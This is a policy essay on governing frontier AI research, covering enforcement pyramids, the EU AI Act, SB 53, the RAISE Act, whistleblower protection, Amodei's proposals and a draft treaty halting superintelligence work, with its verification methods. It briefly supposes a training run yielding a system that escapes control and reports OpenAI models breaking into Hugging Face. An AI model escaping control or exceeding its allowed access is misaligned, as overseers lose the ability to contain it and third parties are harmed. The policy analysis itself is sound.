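Tyler thinks authorities overrate threats of punishment and neglect legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that people ought to obey them. In his research, legitimacy influences compliance more than deterrence does. It depends mainly on whether officials act fairly, which means letting people state their case, applying rules consistently, explaining decisions and treating people with respect. Tyler developed much of this theory, so his review is partly a defense of his own work.

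Authorities can punish people without losing legitimacy. In one study that Tyler cites, police trained in fair treatment patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while people's view of the police improved. AI regulators would presumably gain legitimacy by giving researchers a say in which research is off limits. But that would invite the criticism that Susan Wright and others made of Asilomar, where most of the people judging the risk wanted to do the research.

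The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine persuasion with punishment, which he and Ian Ayres set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their enforcement pyramid, a regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If the company refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Well-meaning companies keep their good motives because the regulator doesn't treat them as criminals, and the threat of losing their licence gives the others a reason to comply.

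The enforcement pyramid is consistent with the finding that only combinations of measures consistently deter corporate crime. It works less well for AI because a regulator needs time, and usually several breaches, to reach the top. If a single training run could produce a system that escapes control, the regulator would have to start near the top, for instance by requiring a licence before the run begins.

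### What AI law requires now

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the current laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. These powers apply wherever a provider is based, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

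The table compares the act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main American state laws on frontier AI.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most advanced models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, assess risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
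| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 1% of what Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers, so a company could treat it as a price for breaking the rule, much as the parents in Haifa treated their fine. Bad publicity might hurt the company more, in which case the legal penalty would again be working through its social consequences.

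It is less clear whether these laws cover research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines how the European law applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is put on the market or into service.

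Pistillo argues that the act could still cover many internal uses, but regards the question as open. A voluntary code of practice is broader in some respects. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of large-scale risk, and signatories agree to continue developing a covered model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But a model built purely to improve other models, and never sold, might fall within the act's research exemption, so the act's coverage is least certain for some of the most dangerous capability research.

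AI companies often use their models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. California's law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models, and to send summaries of those assessments to a state office. A company that has written a plan for managing these risks and followed it can still continue automating AI research.

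None of the three laws requires a licence to train a model, and their penalties fall on companies rather than individual researchers. A researcher in Ana's position today would face almost no personal risk from them.

European enforcement is still near the base of Braithwaite's pyramid. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That month several campaign groups urged European leaders to use every power in the AI Act, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

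Checking those declarations requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Whistleblowers

Colleagues often know about a breach long before any regulator does, as He Jiankui's confidants did. A whistleblower protection law gives colleagues someone to report to and some defence against losing their jobs, so what they know can lead to an investigation.

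California's SB 53 protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no rule. This partly makes up for the loss when a company deletes a promise from its own safety policy, because employees can report the danger without citing a broken promise. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally and keep the person who used it informed.

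However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who works purely on capabilities might be the first to see something alarming but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts.

Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The Commission has good reason to want informants. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It is less clear how well European law could protect an employee in San Francisco from dismissal.

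Paying whistleblowers may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests this as a model for AI, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A reward could make whistleblowers look greedy to colleagues, but it would also compensate them if they could never work in the field again.

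Professional norms affect how many people use whistleblowing channels. If colleagues treat a whistleblower as a traitor, legal protection from dismissal will not save her friendships or get her hired elsewhere. The same law would be far more effective if the profession treated reporting as part of the job.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, also outlines a law for frontier companies. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

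The last proposal would lengthen Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and make it a rule for everyone. The rules written after Asilomar did much the same for biologists. A legal wait would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one of the same length, because its American rivals would have to wait too.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups can. But the power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A law could also exempt small developers from most of its duties, as California's does.

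Evaluators who spend years inside an AI company could still be captured, because they may come to see its risks as its managers do. Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. The US regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and they work for the government rather than the plant.

### An international ban on research

Amodei's law would slow some research but ban none outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much stricter proposal, a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

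The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because better methods let developers get the same result with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone equivalent to about two years of this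 progress.

They therefore want countries to outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to police. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a halt last.

Scher expects a ban to create stigma as well as fear of punishment, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If research speed varies with the square root of effort, progress that previously took 12 months would then take between about three and ten years. If instead 90% of researchers refused to do the work and a fifth of those who refused were replaced, the same progress would take less than two years. Scher calls the estimate for a ban speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments will enforce the ban.

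Governments would have to check that everyone was complying. Of the 28 methods Scher lists, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look best for finding secret projects. In laboratories known to inspectors, software could search code for banned methods and report only suspicious cases to a person, which would help protect trade secrets. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but a determined cheat could easily evade this check.

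Secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research, because a hidden project would then need few people who might reveal it. Legal inspection rights may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has done so.

Scher acknowledges that governments could also abuse these powers to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development threatens freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will only persuade people who think superintelligence is both likely and controllable. There is no political will for the treaty yet, though the EU renewed its push for some kind of global agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November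 2026, according to Uuk.

### What law adds, and where it fails

Law can restrain people who don't share the norm. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary may ignore worried colleagues but still obey a law if breaking it could end his career. Legal limits on chips and training also apply to work done by AI systems, which feel no shame and have no reputation to protect.

Law can also assure each side that its rivals are holding back. In Grace's two-sided game, with a 50% chance of destruction whenever anyone builds, holding back is better only if a side is more than 80% sure that its rival will do the same. Few governments could be that sure of a rival's promise. Inspections could make them more confident, and penalties would lower the threshold. A penalty of two units for building, for example, would lower it to 40%. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages are only illustrative,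 but the calculation shows why a treaty could work without perfect inspections.

Between countries, though, no court can reliably impose penalties, and governments are tempted to exempt themselves. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state that wanted to build dangerous AI in secret could also offer its researchers money, status and colleagues who approve of the work, much as the Soviet Union did with its weapons scientists.

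Lawmakers also have to define the research they forbid. A vague definition could deter researchers from harmless work, as the gain-of-function policy may do, and a precise one would soon be out of date. If the threefold yearly improvement continues, a computing limit left unchanged for two years will permit models that would have needed nine times as much computing power when lawmakers set it.

Legislatures and regulators usually move slowly. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. A profession can change its expectations more quickly. Regulators can make use of this by requiring companies to follow the best current practice instead of a fixed list of tests, but that works only if the profession's standards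 are rising.

Heavy enforcement can undermine the trust that authorities depend on. Tyler describes a spiral in which officials rely on threats, lose people's cooperation and then see no alternative to harsher threats. Several of the methods on Scher's list, such as lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors employees, could start such a spiral among AI researchers. An engineer who thinks the rules are sensible and the inspectors honest might tell them about a hidden data centre, but she might keep quiet after two years of surveillance under a rule she considers foolish. The inspectors would then have few other ways of finding it.
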